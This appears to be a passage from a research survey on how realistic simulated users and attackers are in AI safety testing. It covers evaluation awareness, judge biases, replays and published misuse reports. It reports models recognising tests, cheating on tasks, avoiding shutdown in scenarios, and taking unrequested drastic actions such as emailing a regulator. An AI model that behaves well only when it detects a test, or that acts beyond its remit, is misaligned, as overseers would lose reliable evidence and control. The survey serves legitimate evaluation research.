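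The training reward also affects how human a simulator seems. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that a simulator seemed more human to a model judge when it was rewarded for passing as the real user than when it was rewarded for similarity to the user's actual reply. Neither study set out to simulate people seeking harmful help.

### Real misuse can look like a test

When the judge in the prompt-generator study mistook a real WildChat conversation for the test, it still often cited the harmful subject as a reason, but rarely a neat story or unrealistic behaviour. A neat story is therefore a fairly good sign that a conversation is artificial, but the judge's reliance on harmful subjects mostly reflects its assumptions.

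Kissane and colleagues found the same bias when they compared real transcripts with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated routine coding sessions the most realistic, conversations with vulnerable users less realistic, and conversations with harmful requests the least realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

A simulation can therefore score badly because it represents misuse accurately. Suppose that real refund disputes win only 20% of comparisons with routine questions about orders. A perfect simulation of a dispute would also win 20%. If a tester made the simulated customer less insistent until the win rate reached 50%, the conversation would no longer resemble a real dispute. The tester should compare generated disputes with real ones, or at least measure the win rate of real disputes against the same routine questions.

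Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the simulation, such as a fake tool result, while task-driven awareness comes from what the model is asked to do. To isolate environment-driven awareness, they summarised real coding sessions from their own institute and had Petri recreate the tasks with realistic tools. Most models did worse than chance at telling the recreations from the originals, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the scenarios involved sabotaging safety research, the models could still identify the tests despite the same tools, often because the situation was so sensitive.

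Better tools cannot remove that second kind of suspicion, which comes from the task itself. Kissane and colleagues tried a high-stakes scenario in which the target had a chance to prevent its own shutdown. Even with real deployment materials, the win rate was close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more realistic detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Souly and colleagues point out that task-driven suspicion does not necessarily invalidate a test, because the model would probably also be suspicious of the same task in real use.

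### Filtering out implausible messages

Petri's realism classifier can make the auditor rewrite an implausible action. It is meant to remove flaws in the simulation, such as inconsistent tool results or users who behave oddly, without changing deliberate parts of the scenario, such as giving the target unusual authority. Anthropic says the boundary between the two is not always clear, so the classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

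Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand. It added specific names and places, removed language implying that nobody was supervising the target, and moved opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation, where they were less obvious. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so using both would lower a rate of 20% to about 10.5%.

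If the two measures worked independently, together they would achieve about 51% ($1 - 0.783 \times 0.628$), so their effects overlap only slightly. But Anthropic had refined both by repeatedly checking whether targets' outputs stated that they were in a test. This may have led the auditor to avoid whatever triggers such statements without making the tests equally hard to recognise. Anthropic expected some effect on unspoken awareness too, but had no concrete evidence of its size.

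### Supplying real materials

To test a coding agent, the auditor normally has to invent a system prompt, a set of tools and a whole codebase (the files that make up a program). Kissane and colleagues instead gave it a library of real examples to copy or adapt. They ran 50 conversations across five scenarios that tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat on a programming task. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

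A separate analysis, using a single, more general scenario about cheating, also counted how often the judge gave each reason. With real materials, the judge called transcripts "too clean" much less often. It mentioned contradictory tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase was harder for the auditor to keep track of. Codebases less closely related to the task worked almost as well. The main weakness of the result is that the comparison set was 25 sessions from one researcher's own work.

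Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and ran the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code. Their system, DISH, intercepts the traffic between the product and the model, so the target sees the product's real instructions and tools while the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results. They combined it with a second technique, critique refinement, which works on any kind of conversation:

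1. The auditor drafts its next action.
2. A copy of the target model reads the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one.

In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of this, and the four winners then met in a knockout. The win rates, with the target model itself as the judge, were as follows:

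| Target | Standard Petri | Petri with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The rate at least tripled for two of the targets and nearly tripled for a third, but all four remained far below 50%. In coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but the win rate with DISH was no higher than 3% for the other four targets. Adding critique refinement gave the best result for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

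Some of the remaining gap persists even when the task comes from a real session. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started conversations from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each with the original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the better of the two techniques won less than 20% of the time. Souly and colleagues came close to parity in a similar test with older models. Newer models may be better at spotting a simulation, although the two experiments also differed in their tools and transcripts.

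### What realism costs

Critique refinement can also make a conversation more realistic by moving it away from what the tester wanted to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score how closely each conversation followed its seed, from 0 to 1. Refinement lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other targets. When GPT-5.5 gave advice on a draft, it took the scenario's purpose into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The win rate still improved in scenarios where the conversation stayed close to its seed, so drift accounts for only part of the gain.

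Another concern is that the auditor may partly be learning what one model rates as realistic, because copies of the target advise it, choose between its drafts and judge the finished transcript. An attacker can similarly learn the mistakes of the judge that scores it. In early experiments the gains also appeared when other models were the judges, so this is less likely to explain the whole improvement.

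Realism also competes with other uses of the same computing budget. Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing to let the auditor continue for 235 turns and roll back to try different branches. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch reached a win rate of 18%, against 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. But the branch with the worst behaviour was more worrying than what critique refinement typically produced. A shop that only wants to find ways to extract a refund should probably use the budget for more attempts, while realism is more useful to a shop that wants to know how the bot will treat its customers.

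### Whether realism changes the target's behaviour

If models behave well in tests because they recognise them, more realistic tests should find more misbehaviour. The results are mixed:

- Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in realistic tests, but the estimate was very uncertain.
- With critique refinement, the overall score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5.
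- In Petri 2.0, most targets misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of awareness, because making a test more realistic also changed the situation. When Anthropic read the Petri 2.0 transcripts, it found that some targets had missed the opportunities for bad behaviour, which were now less prominent. A lower score in that case is weak evidence of how the target would act if it noticed such an opportunity.

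Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the opposite movements of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 to a similar cause. In standard Petri, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, after it saw clear evidence of wrongdoing and could not reach anyone responsible. The refined conversations usually gave it someone to contact, and it raised the problem with them instead. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the auditor stated them openly, but it went along more often when they came up gradually in routine work.

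The shoe shop would see the same thing if its simulated customer switched from demanding a refund to asking about vouchers. The bot might comply more often because the new request is harder to recognise as a refund, even if it never treats the conversation as a possible test. To measure the effect of treating it as a test, the tester would have to keep the request the same and change only the signs that the customer is simulated.

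### How the judge affects the win rate

The order in which a judge reads two transcripts can change its verdict. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, generated transcripts had a win rate 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second than when they came first. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. These figures come from only ten generated and ten real transcripts, but the effect for Sonnet was large and also appeared with transcripts made from real deployment materials.

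Showing each pair in both orders makes the comparison fair, but does not remove the effect of position from the average. Suppose the judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in a share $b$ of comparisons, and otherwise picks the generated one with probability $w^*$. The difference between the two orders is then $b$, and the average win rate is

$$w = \frac{b}{2} + (1-b)\,w^* .$$

A judge with $b = 0.4$ would give even an obvious fake a win rate of 20%. Averaged over both orders, the generated transcripts' win rate was between 28% and 45% with the Sonnet judge and between 4.4% and 7% with the Opus judge. Solving for $w^*$ gives between 11% and 43% for Sonnet and between 0% and 4% for Opus. Nearly all of the generated transcripts' wins with the Opus judge could therefore come from the order of presentation.

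The same two judges were much harsher when they gave absolute scores. Every real transcript had a higher average rating than every generated one, so the predicted win rate for generated transcripts was 0%. That prediction is somewhat too severe because it treats even a tiny lead in average rating as a certain win. After accounting for position, the Opus judge's ratings roughly agree with its comparisons, but the Sonnet judge's do not.

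Kissane and colleagues also used Sonnet 4.5 as their judge, so position may have raised their 32.8%. If they balanced the order, position can't have had such a strong effect on the 4.6% for standard Petri, because a value of $b$ above 0.3 would have given at least 15%. A judge probably relies on position more when the transcripts are harder to tell apart. The increase from 4.6% to 32.8% would then still reflect greater realism, but 32.8% would overstate how convincing the transcripts were.

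The judge's ability matters even more. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, the same auditor wrote all the conversations, but standard Petri's win rate was 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as target and judge, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. The weakest model usually judged the simulations more realistic than real conversations, while the strongest almost always recognised them. A win rate published this year may therefore be a poor guide to how well a stronger model will recognise the same kind of conversation next year.

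### Whose replies the judge is reading

A transcript also contains the assistant's replies, which can influence a judge meant to assess the user. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, one at a time. The models had a 76% to 89% chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which corresponds to win rates of 24% down to 11%. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial model families.

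In a separate experiment, six models each generated replies in real coding conversations and judged how real one another's transcripts looked. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in the realism scores, although all the transcripts represented real use. Transcripts with replies from Claude models generally looked the most real, whichever model was judging. If the shop compares simulated conversations with a GPT bot to real conversations with a Claude bot, the judge may be responding to the difference between the bots.

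Replacing the final messages did not solve this. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, and the original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation. They recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the judge when they exist.

The wording of the question can affect a judge's answer as much as the transcript does. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the likely motivation behind the interaction. When asked where the interaction had come from, it gave the opposite answer for more than 89% of the same transcripts. Asking only one question could therefore make a test look well disguised or obvious, depending on the wording.

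### OpenAI's comparison of tests, replays and real use

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest detection experiment so far. It compared conventional tests, real ChatGPT conversations and replays, which keep the opening of a real conversation and have a model write the next reply. OpenAI uses replays to forecast a model's behaviour before release. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in all three groups, and separate copies of it classified each transcript as a test or real use.

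The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its overseers would check its work.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
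| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four sets of capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

A model that behaved well only when it classified a conversation as a test would pass almost all of these tests but could still misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real conversations when asked, but it does not show that the model acts on this distinction.

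The near-perfect detection of conventional tests is weaker evidence about how detectable simulated users are. The capability tests included mathematics problems and programming tasks, and the detector relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. An attacker model writing as an ordinary customer would be harder to detect from such features, although the low win rates of Petri's conversations suggest that other features often reveal it.

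Replays pass as real use largely because the user's messages come from an actual person and only the last reply is new. Replaying works well for chat, but an agent's next turn may involve hundreds of tool calls, whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. An unreleased model also can't safely be given access to live systems.

Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, using internal coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the codebase from the right date, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all these materials, and 11.6% of the time without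 them.

Both endings follow from the same request, so the judge cannot reject one just because its subject is suspicious. This avoids the bias against harmful conversations that affects comparisons between unrelated transcripts. But the simulator could consult what had really happened. The researchers had also tuned it over eight rounds against a judge they were improving at the same time, so a new judge might still find differences.

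The result also covers only simulated tools, since real employees had written the requests. The shoe shop could take a real complaint, keep everything through the customer's third message, and let a new bot answer that message using a simulated order-lookup tool. If the new bot replies differently from the old one, the customer's recorded fourth message may no longer fit, and an attacker model would have to write a new one.

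## Comparisons with records of real users and real misuse

Testers need records of real conversations, both to replay them and to check whether simulated customers behave like real ones. Researchers have compared simulated users in some detail with several large public collections of ordinary chats. There is much less public evidence about people who seek harmful help. It consists mainly of contest archives and selected cases that AI companies describe, so outsiders cannot yet make the same comparison for simulated attackers.

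### Public collections of chats

Two of these collections are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations. WildChat's first release was about the same size, and the collection has since grown to several million. WildChat comes from free chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) explains that visitors could use OpenAI's models without an account if they twice agreed to let researchers collect and publish what they wrote. The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024, and about half of it is in English.

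People who visit Hugging Face probably know more about technology than most chatbot users. A free service with no login may also have attracted people with little money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to try explicit or forbidden requests. Nobody can check this because the users are anonymous. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias because it includes conversations from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare anonymous models and vote for the better answer. People who are comparing models probably ask different questions from people who need help.

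A few heavy users can also dominate a collection. Gupta and colleagues had a language model classify 573,453 English conversations in WildChat, and 34% of them contained a request for fiction. Only 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of those conversations. When the researchers kept one conversation per user, the share requesting fiction fell to 7.1%. The 34% figure suits a tester who wants to know how often this service handled fiction, and the 7.1% figure one who wants to simulate a typical visitor. Testers face the same choice when estimating the share $w_i$ of any kind of misuse, since one persistent person can produce hundreds of conversations.

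Contest archives contain more attacks, but the attacks come from people who were invited to make them. Two public archives come from events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and contain 6,399 and 72,050 entries. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) read a sample of these entries, along with chats from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their wildest conversations. Most of what they read was not an attack. People asked general-knowledge questions or tried out the system, probably to prepare for a later attempt.

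### The misuse that AI companies report

AI companies hold the logs of misuse on their own services, and since 2024 OpenAI has published regular reports on cases it has stopped. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers ten cases, including deceptive job offers, covert political influence and cyberattacks. The October 2025 edition describes people who added AI to work they were already doing. One scam network, apparently in Cambodia, wanted to make its operations more efficient and free of errors.

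Some of these people used several models. An influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says such operations usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages.

A single conversation can therefore contain only a small and innocent-looking part of the misuse. Suppose someone has one model invent a sad story about a pair of shoes, has a second model correct the spelling, and pastes the result into the shoe shop's chat window. The shop's bot receives only one polished message. A simulated customer who makes up the whole story while chatting with the bot gives both the bot and the judge much more evidence.

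Anthropic's reports show misuse shifting from chatting with AI towards using agents to carry out the work. In August 2025, Anthropic described a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and services that created false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

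One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had agents check whether security products were detecting its malicious software. When the software was detected, the agents rebuilt it and tried again. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions behind this process. In a separate criminal case, the attacker spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations. A simulated conversation of ten or even thirty turns covers a very small part of such an operation.

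*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the most systematic figures. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares a summary of each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques. About 69% had used it to develop tools such as malicious software, but only 6.5% to move through a network they had already entered. About 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so tests limited to a chat window would miss how most of these accounts usually worked.

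Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much damage was possible. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

None of these figures describes typical misuse. Anthropic says that it picked the cases in its September report because they were notable and new. Guru and colleagues chose accounts that they knew enough about to classify, which probably favours long and busy ones. If $w_i$ is the true share of misuse of type $i$ and $d_i$ is the chance that the company detects and documents it, the share of that type in the published record is

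$$\frac{w_i \, d_i}{\sum_j w_j \, d_j} .$$

Suppose 95% of misuse is brief attempts and 5% is long operations, and the company documents 1% of the brief attempts and half of the long operations. Long operations would then make up 72% of the record. A tester can use the reports to write scenarios that people have attempted, but not to decide how many of each kind to include.

### Why outsiders have no corpus of real attacks

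Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues point out that the companies that could supply this data own it, guard it, and gain nothing financially by revealing how people use their products.

Privacy is another obstacle. WildChat removed names and email addresses automatically, but other researchers still found sensitive information in the published conversations. Logs of fraud or hacking would also contain information about victims, who never agreed to share it. WildChat depends on users' consent, which someone planning a crime has a reason to withhold.

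Publication could also teach people how to attack. Creo and colleagues warn that if researchers reveal methods more sophisticated than those already in use, ordinary users could copy them before developers have a defence. A trusted institute could reduce this risk by holding the logs and letting approved researchers run comparisons on them, but the logs would still leave out people whose misuse nobody detected.

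### How complex real attempts are

Creo and colleagues asked whether people write more complicated messages when they try to get past a model's safeguards. They pooled 2.2 million entries from six public datasets, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and the two DEF CON archives. They had no record of what each user intended, so they relied on automatic scores for toxic language. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the assistant scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together about 5% of the total.

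From a sample of 103,981 conversations, they calculated a dozen measures of complexity. These included the length of a message, the variety of its vocabulary, how far a computer could compress it and how easily a small language model could predict it. To compare two groups, they used Cliff's delta,

$$\delta = \Pr(X > Y) - \Pr(X < Y) ,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the values for random members of each group. It is zero if neither group tends to have higher values, and they treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

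Only three of 36 comparisons exceeded that limit. The largest difference, 0.20, was in length, so a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary one about 60% of the time. The two DEF CON events differed from each other much more, with a delta of −0.45 for length. Within WildChat, users' messages did not become more toxic or more complex over time. The assistant's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to updates of OpenAI's models.

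They conclude that there is a practical limit to how complex ordinary people's attacks get, and that developers are not in an endless arms race with them. The weak point in this argument is that they identify attacks by toxic language. Gupta and colleagues found that 71% of the English WildChat conversations flagged as toxic also contain a request for fiction, so many of the supposed jailbreaks are probably violent or erotic stories. This method would also count a polite request for help with fraud as a normal conversation.

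Most of the measures also describe messages one at a time, so a clever plan to spread a request over six plain questions would look simple at every step. The results are still a useful warning to testers that long, intricate messages produced by a search procedure are unlikely to resemble what most people type. But the study came out in July 2025, before most of the agent-run operations in Anthropic's latest report, and it provides little evidence about groups that build their own software around a model.

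### How far benchmarks are from ordinary chats

Kaur compared the content of messages instead of their complexity, using AdvBench, HarmBench and 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur used two measures of similarity, one that gave extra weight to distinctive words and one that used embeddings. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

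This shows that the benchmarks are narrow and unlike ordinary traffic, as expected for lists of harmful requests. Baking questions would probably also resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary queries. A more informative baseline would be the similarity of ordinary queries to one another. If that were also about 0.055, a benchmark prompt would be as similar to a random query as another random query is.

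Kaur also measured distances between whole sets of prompts, using methods that compare distributions. The distances ranged from 0.014 to 0.022 between AdvBench and HarmBench, and from 0.014 to 0.020 between a benchmark and the real queries. The two benchmarks were thus about as far from each other as from ordinary chats. A model's result on one may be a poor guide to its result on the other, let alone to its behaviour in use.

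Even a short distance between test and real conversations would not guarantee that a bot that passes the test also works in real use. Suppose the shoe shop's bot fails only when customers mention a gift card, and they mention one in most real disputes but in almost no test conversations. The bot could pass the whole test and still fail in most real disputes.

Kaur notes that the comparison covers only ordinary chats, while a deployed model also receives attacks. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary chats and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. The figures are therefore not evidence that benchmark attacks differ from real ones.

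Creo and colleagues found that real attacks resemble ordinary chats in complexity, while Kaur found that benchmarks differ from ordinary chats in subject matter and wording. Together, these findings also don't show that benchmarks differ from real attacks, because a request for something dangerous can be as short and simple as a request for a cake recipe and still differ from it in subject matter.

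### Simulated users on everyday tasks

Researchers know much more about simulated users who want ordinary help, because they can give a simulator a real user's task and compare the results. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) built a framework for this comparison called realsim. They selected about 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user spent at least four turns on a single task. The conversations covered 16 domains, from travel planning to mental health. A language model summarised each task, and seven simulators then pursued it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

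The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: what users were trying to do at each turn, the feedback they gave, their emotions, the personal details they revealed, their knowledge, the length of their messages, their style and their errors. For dimensions with categories, such as feedback, they used the total variation distance,

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left| p_i - q_i \right| ,$$

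where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of category $i$ among real and simulated users. Multiplied by 100, it gives the percentage of simulated cases that would have to change category to match the real distribution.

Three of the models each simulated users in two ways, once as a generic "human user" and once with a specific persona written for the task, which made six simulators. The seventh, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages from WildChat.

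| | User turns | Words per conversation | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | | |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 7.0 | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, specific persona | 6.3 | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.0 | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, specific persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
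| Gemma 3, generic | 4.3 | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, specific persona | 5.2 | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

All the prompted models wrote far too much and gave much more positive feedback than real people do. When given a specific persona, each model wrote even more and differed even more from real users in the personal details it revealed. A model told to play a newly diagnosed diabetic tends to mention the diagnosis, whereas a real patient might just ask what to eat. Elaborate personas for simulated attackers may cause the same problem.

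The comparison also shows that simulated conversations can match the average length of real ones while their lengths are distributed differently. GPT-4o-mini with the generic persona averaged 7.0 turns, the same as real users. But when the real and simulated conversations are each sorted by length and paired in order, the paired lengths differ by 0.9 turns on average (the Wasserstein distance). Part of this difference comes from the simulation's rules, which prevented simulated users from leaving before turn four and cut them off after turn ten.

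UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, but it had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from the collection it had trained on. Liu and colleagues also had it regenerate any message longer than 25 words, which helps explain why it wrote so little.

### People and simulators with the same agent

A second experiment used recruited participants instead of old logs. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or an online shop. They worked through 165 tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also see how much people differ from one another.

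For each feature of behaviour, they compared the human value $H$ with the simulator's value $M$ using the score

$$100 \times \frac{2 \min(M, H)}{M + H} ,$$

which is 100 when the two are equal. About 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which scores 7. The researchers averaged such scores within four areas of behaviour and combined them with two measures of how well the simulators matched people's task outcomes and ratings. Human groups scored 92.7 against one another on the combined index, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

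The simulators also tended to give all their information at once. Where a real customer might first write only that they need help with a return, a simulated one is more likely to include a full name, email address, order number and date. When something went wrong, people complained, but simulators often politely tried another approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures come from matching words and phrases in all messages, so they measure a general habit, not reactions to particular mistakes by the agent.

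Because the simulated customers were easier to deal with, the agent completed up to 77.8% of tasks with them, compared with 63.6% with people. UserLM, which did best in realsim, was an exception. It scored only 62.0 on the combined index, and the agent did worse with it than with people, probably because UserLM was bad at following the instructions for its role. This suggests that a simulator may write like a person but still fail to pursue a complicated goal as a person would.

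Zhou and colleagues tried to fix these faults by describing them in the simulator's instructions. In a small trial with 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini behaved more like a human on some measures, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its task outcomes moved further from those of people. The human participants were also role-playing and would not have lost money or missed a flight, so they may have been calmer than real customers.

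### Single messages and giving up

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a narrower comparison in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They hid the user's last message in 998 WildChat conversations and asked GPT-5 to write what the user would most likely say next. A smaller model then rated the real and generated messages from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the generated ones 2.94. The gap was largest, at 1.56 points, for how gradually the messages gave information.

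These scores measure how closely a message fits a description of typical users. A real person who writes a long, formal letter would score low, and a simulator that writes curt fragments could score high. Overall, people's ratings of simulated requests agreed fairly well with the model's (rank correlation 0.80), but they agreed much less on informality (0.44).

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when a real user would give up. They used 735 WildChat conversations that the user had abandoned after eight turns, and asked models after each turn whether the user would now leave. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right turn in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.4 in 3.9%. Choosing one of the eight turns at random would have been right 12.5% of the time.

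Making a model more "user-like" in general did not solve the problem. When the researchers strengthened a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the user's role, its messages became shorter and more casual. But when it played a struggling mathematics student, the share of its messages expressing doubt rose from 39.4% to 57.2%, further from the 33.7% found in real students' messages.

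### How users react to disagreement

A simulator can have the right average level of politeness or persistence and still react to the wrong things. Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* The study used WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said. A simulator read the same conversation and wrote the next message, and another model judged whether the real and simulated users had pushed back. Huang's measure is

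$$D = \Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}} ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the rate of pushback after a challenge minus the rate after an endorsement. A simulator that is always a little too argumentative can still score zero.

Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a version of GPT-6, did so after 27.1% of each, which gives $D = -0.12$. The simulator responded mostly to whether the assistant was right. It pushed back after 21% of the challenges that a judge model considered correct and 49% of those the judge considered incorrect. For real users, the rates were 19% and 24%. In some conversations, the assistant endorsed a mistaken claim and the simulator corrected it, although the simulator was supposed to play the person who had made the claim.

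Other models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. It therefore reacted to disagreement at least as strongly as real users did, but it was far more argumentative overall. Showing the main simulator examples of real replies made its overall rate of pushback more realistic but did not make it respond to disagreement. The size of the gap is uncertain. The main simulator often replied to a challenge by saying the assistant had misunderstood, and counting about half of these replies as pushback would reduce the gap to between −0.08 and −0.05. With one alternative judge, the gap was near zero.

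### Which faults simulated attackers probably share

The excessive politeness and length probably carry over to safety tests, because developers have already seen them there. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. After the researchers gave them new instructions about style and told them to leave if the chatbot was no longer helping, their messages became shorter and many left in apparent frustration. This shows that instructions can reduce the faults, but not that the conversations now match those of real people in crisis.

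Simulated attackers probably also give information too neatly. Like a simulated customer, an attacker model usually knows its whole scenario from the start, and judges who compared generated conversations with real ones complained that the stories developed too tidily. This could raise or lower the success rate. A customer who explains everything at once may persuade a bot that would have doubted a vague story, or may make it obvious that the refund is against the rules and be refused sooner.

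Patience matters more for the numbers. Suppose each message from the customer has a probability $h$ of getting the forbidden refund, and after each refusal the customer carries on with probability $c$. Within $T$ turns, the customer succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c^{\,t-1} (1-h)^{t-1} \, h .$$

With $h = 0.05$ and ten turns, a simulated customer who never gives up succeeds 40% of the time. A real customer who has a 30% chance of giving up after each refusal succeeds only 15% of the time. The simulated customer's persistence makes the agent look more capable in an ordinary test and less safe in an adversarial one.

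That correction suits casual misuse, such as a customer who tries once. The criminals and spies in Anthropic's reports kept going for weeks, using software that could run without breaks, so a limit of ten turns probably makes simulated attackers less persistent than these real ones. The tester has to decide which kind of user to simulate before choosing when the simulated user should stop.

No public study has compared how real and simulated attackers react to a refusal. Huang's results suggest a possible fault in the simulations: a simulated customer presses hardest when the bot has misquoted the policy, while a real customer presses because the bot refused. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a simulated attacker may change its approach too readily. But both studies concern people with legitimate goals, and someone who knows that a request is forbidden may react quite differently.

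It is also unclear whether specially trained attackers have any of these faults, because most of the simulators in these comparisons were ordinary assistant models told to play a user. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so an attacker trained this way may become less polite if rudeness works better, and it may develop habits that neither assistants nor real users have.

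An AI company could test much of this on its own logs without publishing any attacks. It could summarise the goals of banned accounts, have simulated attackers pursue the same goals, and compare the simulated conversations with the real ones as Liu and colleagues did, releasing only the distances between them. Testers could use the results to decide whether to make their simulated attackers blunter, less patient or less tidy. However, the comparison would cover only the real attackers that the company had caught.

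## Forecasts checked against behaviour after release

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts failures in use is to write down a predicted failure rate, release the model and count the failures. The shoe shop's owner could estimate from tests that a new bot will grant four forbidden refunds in every 10,000 chats, then put it to work and count the refunds. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT in its study of replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues argue in a forum post about the study that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

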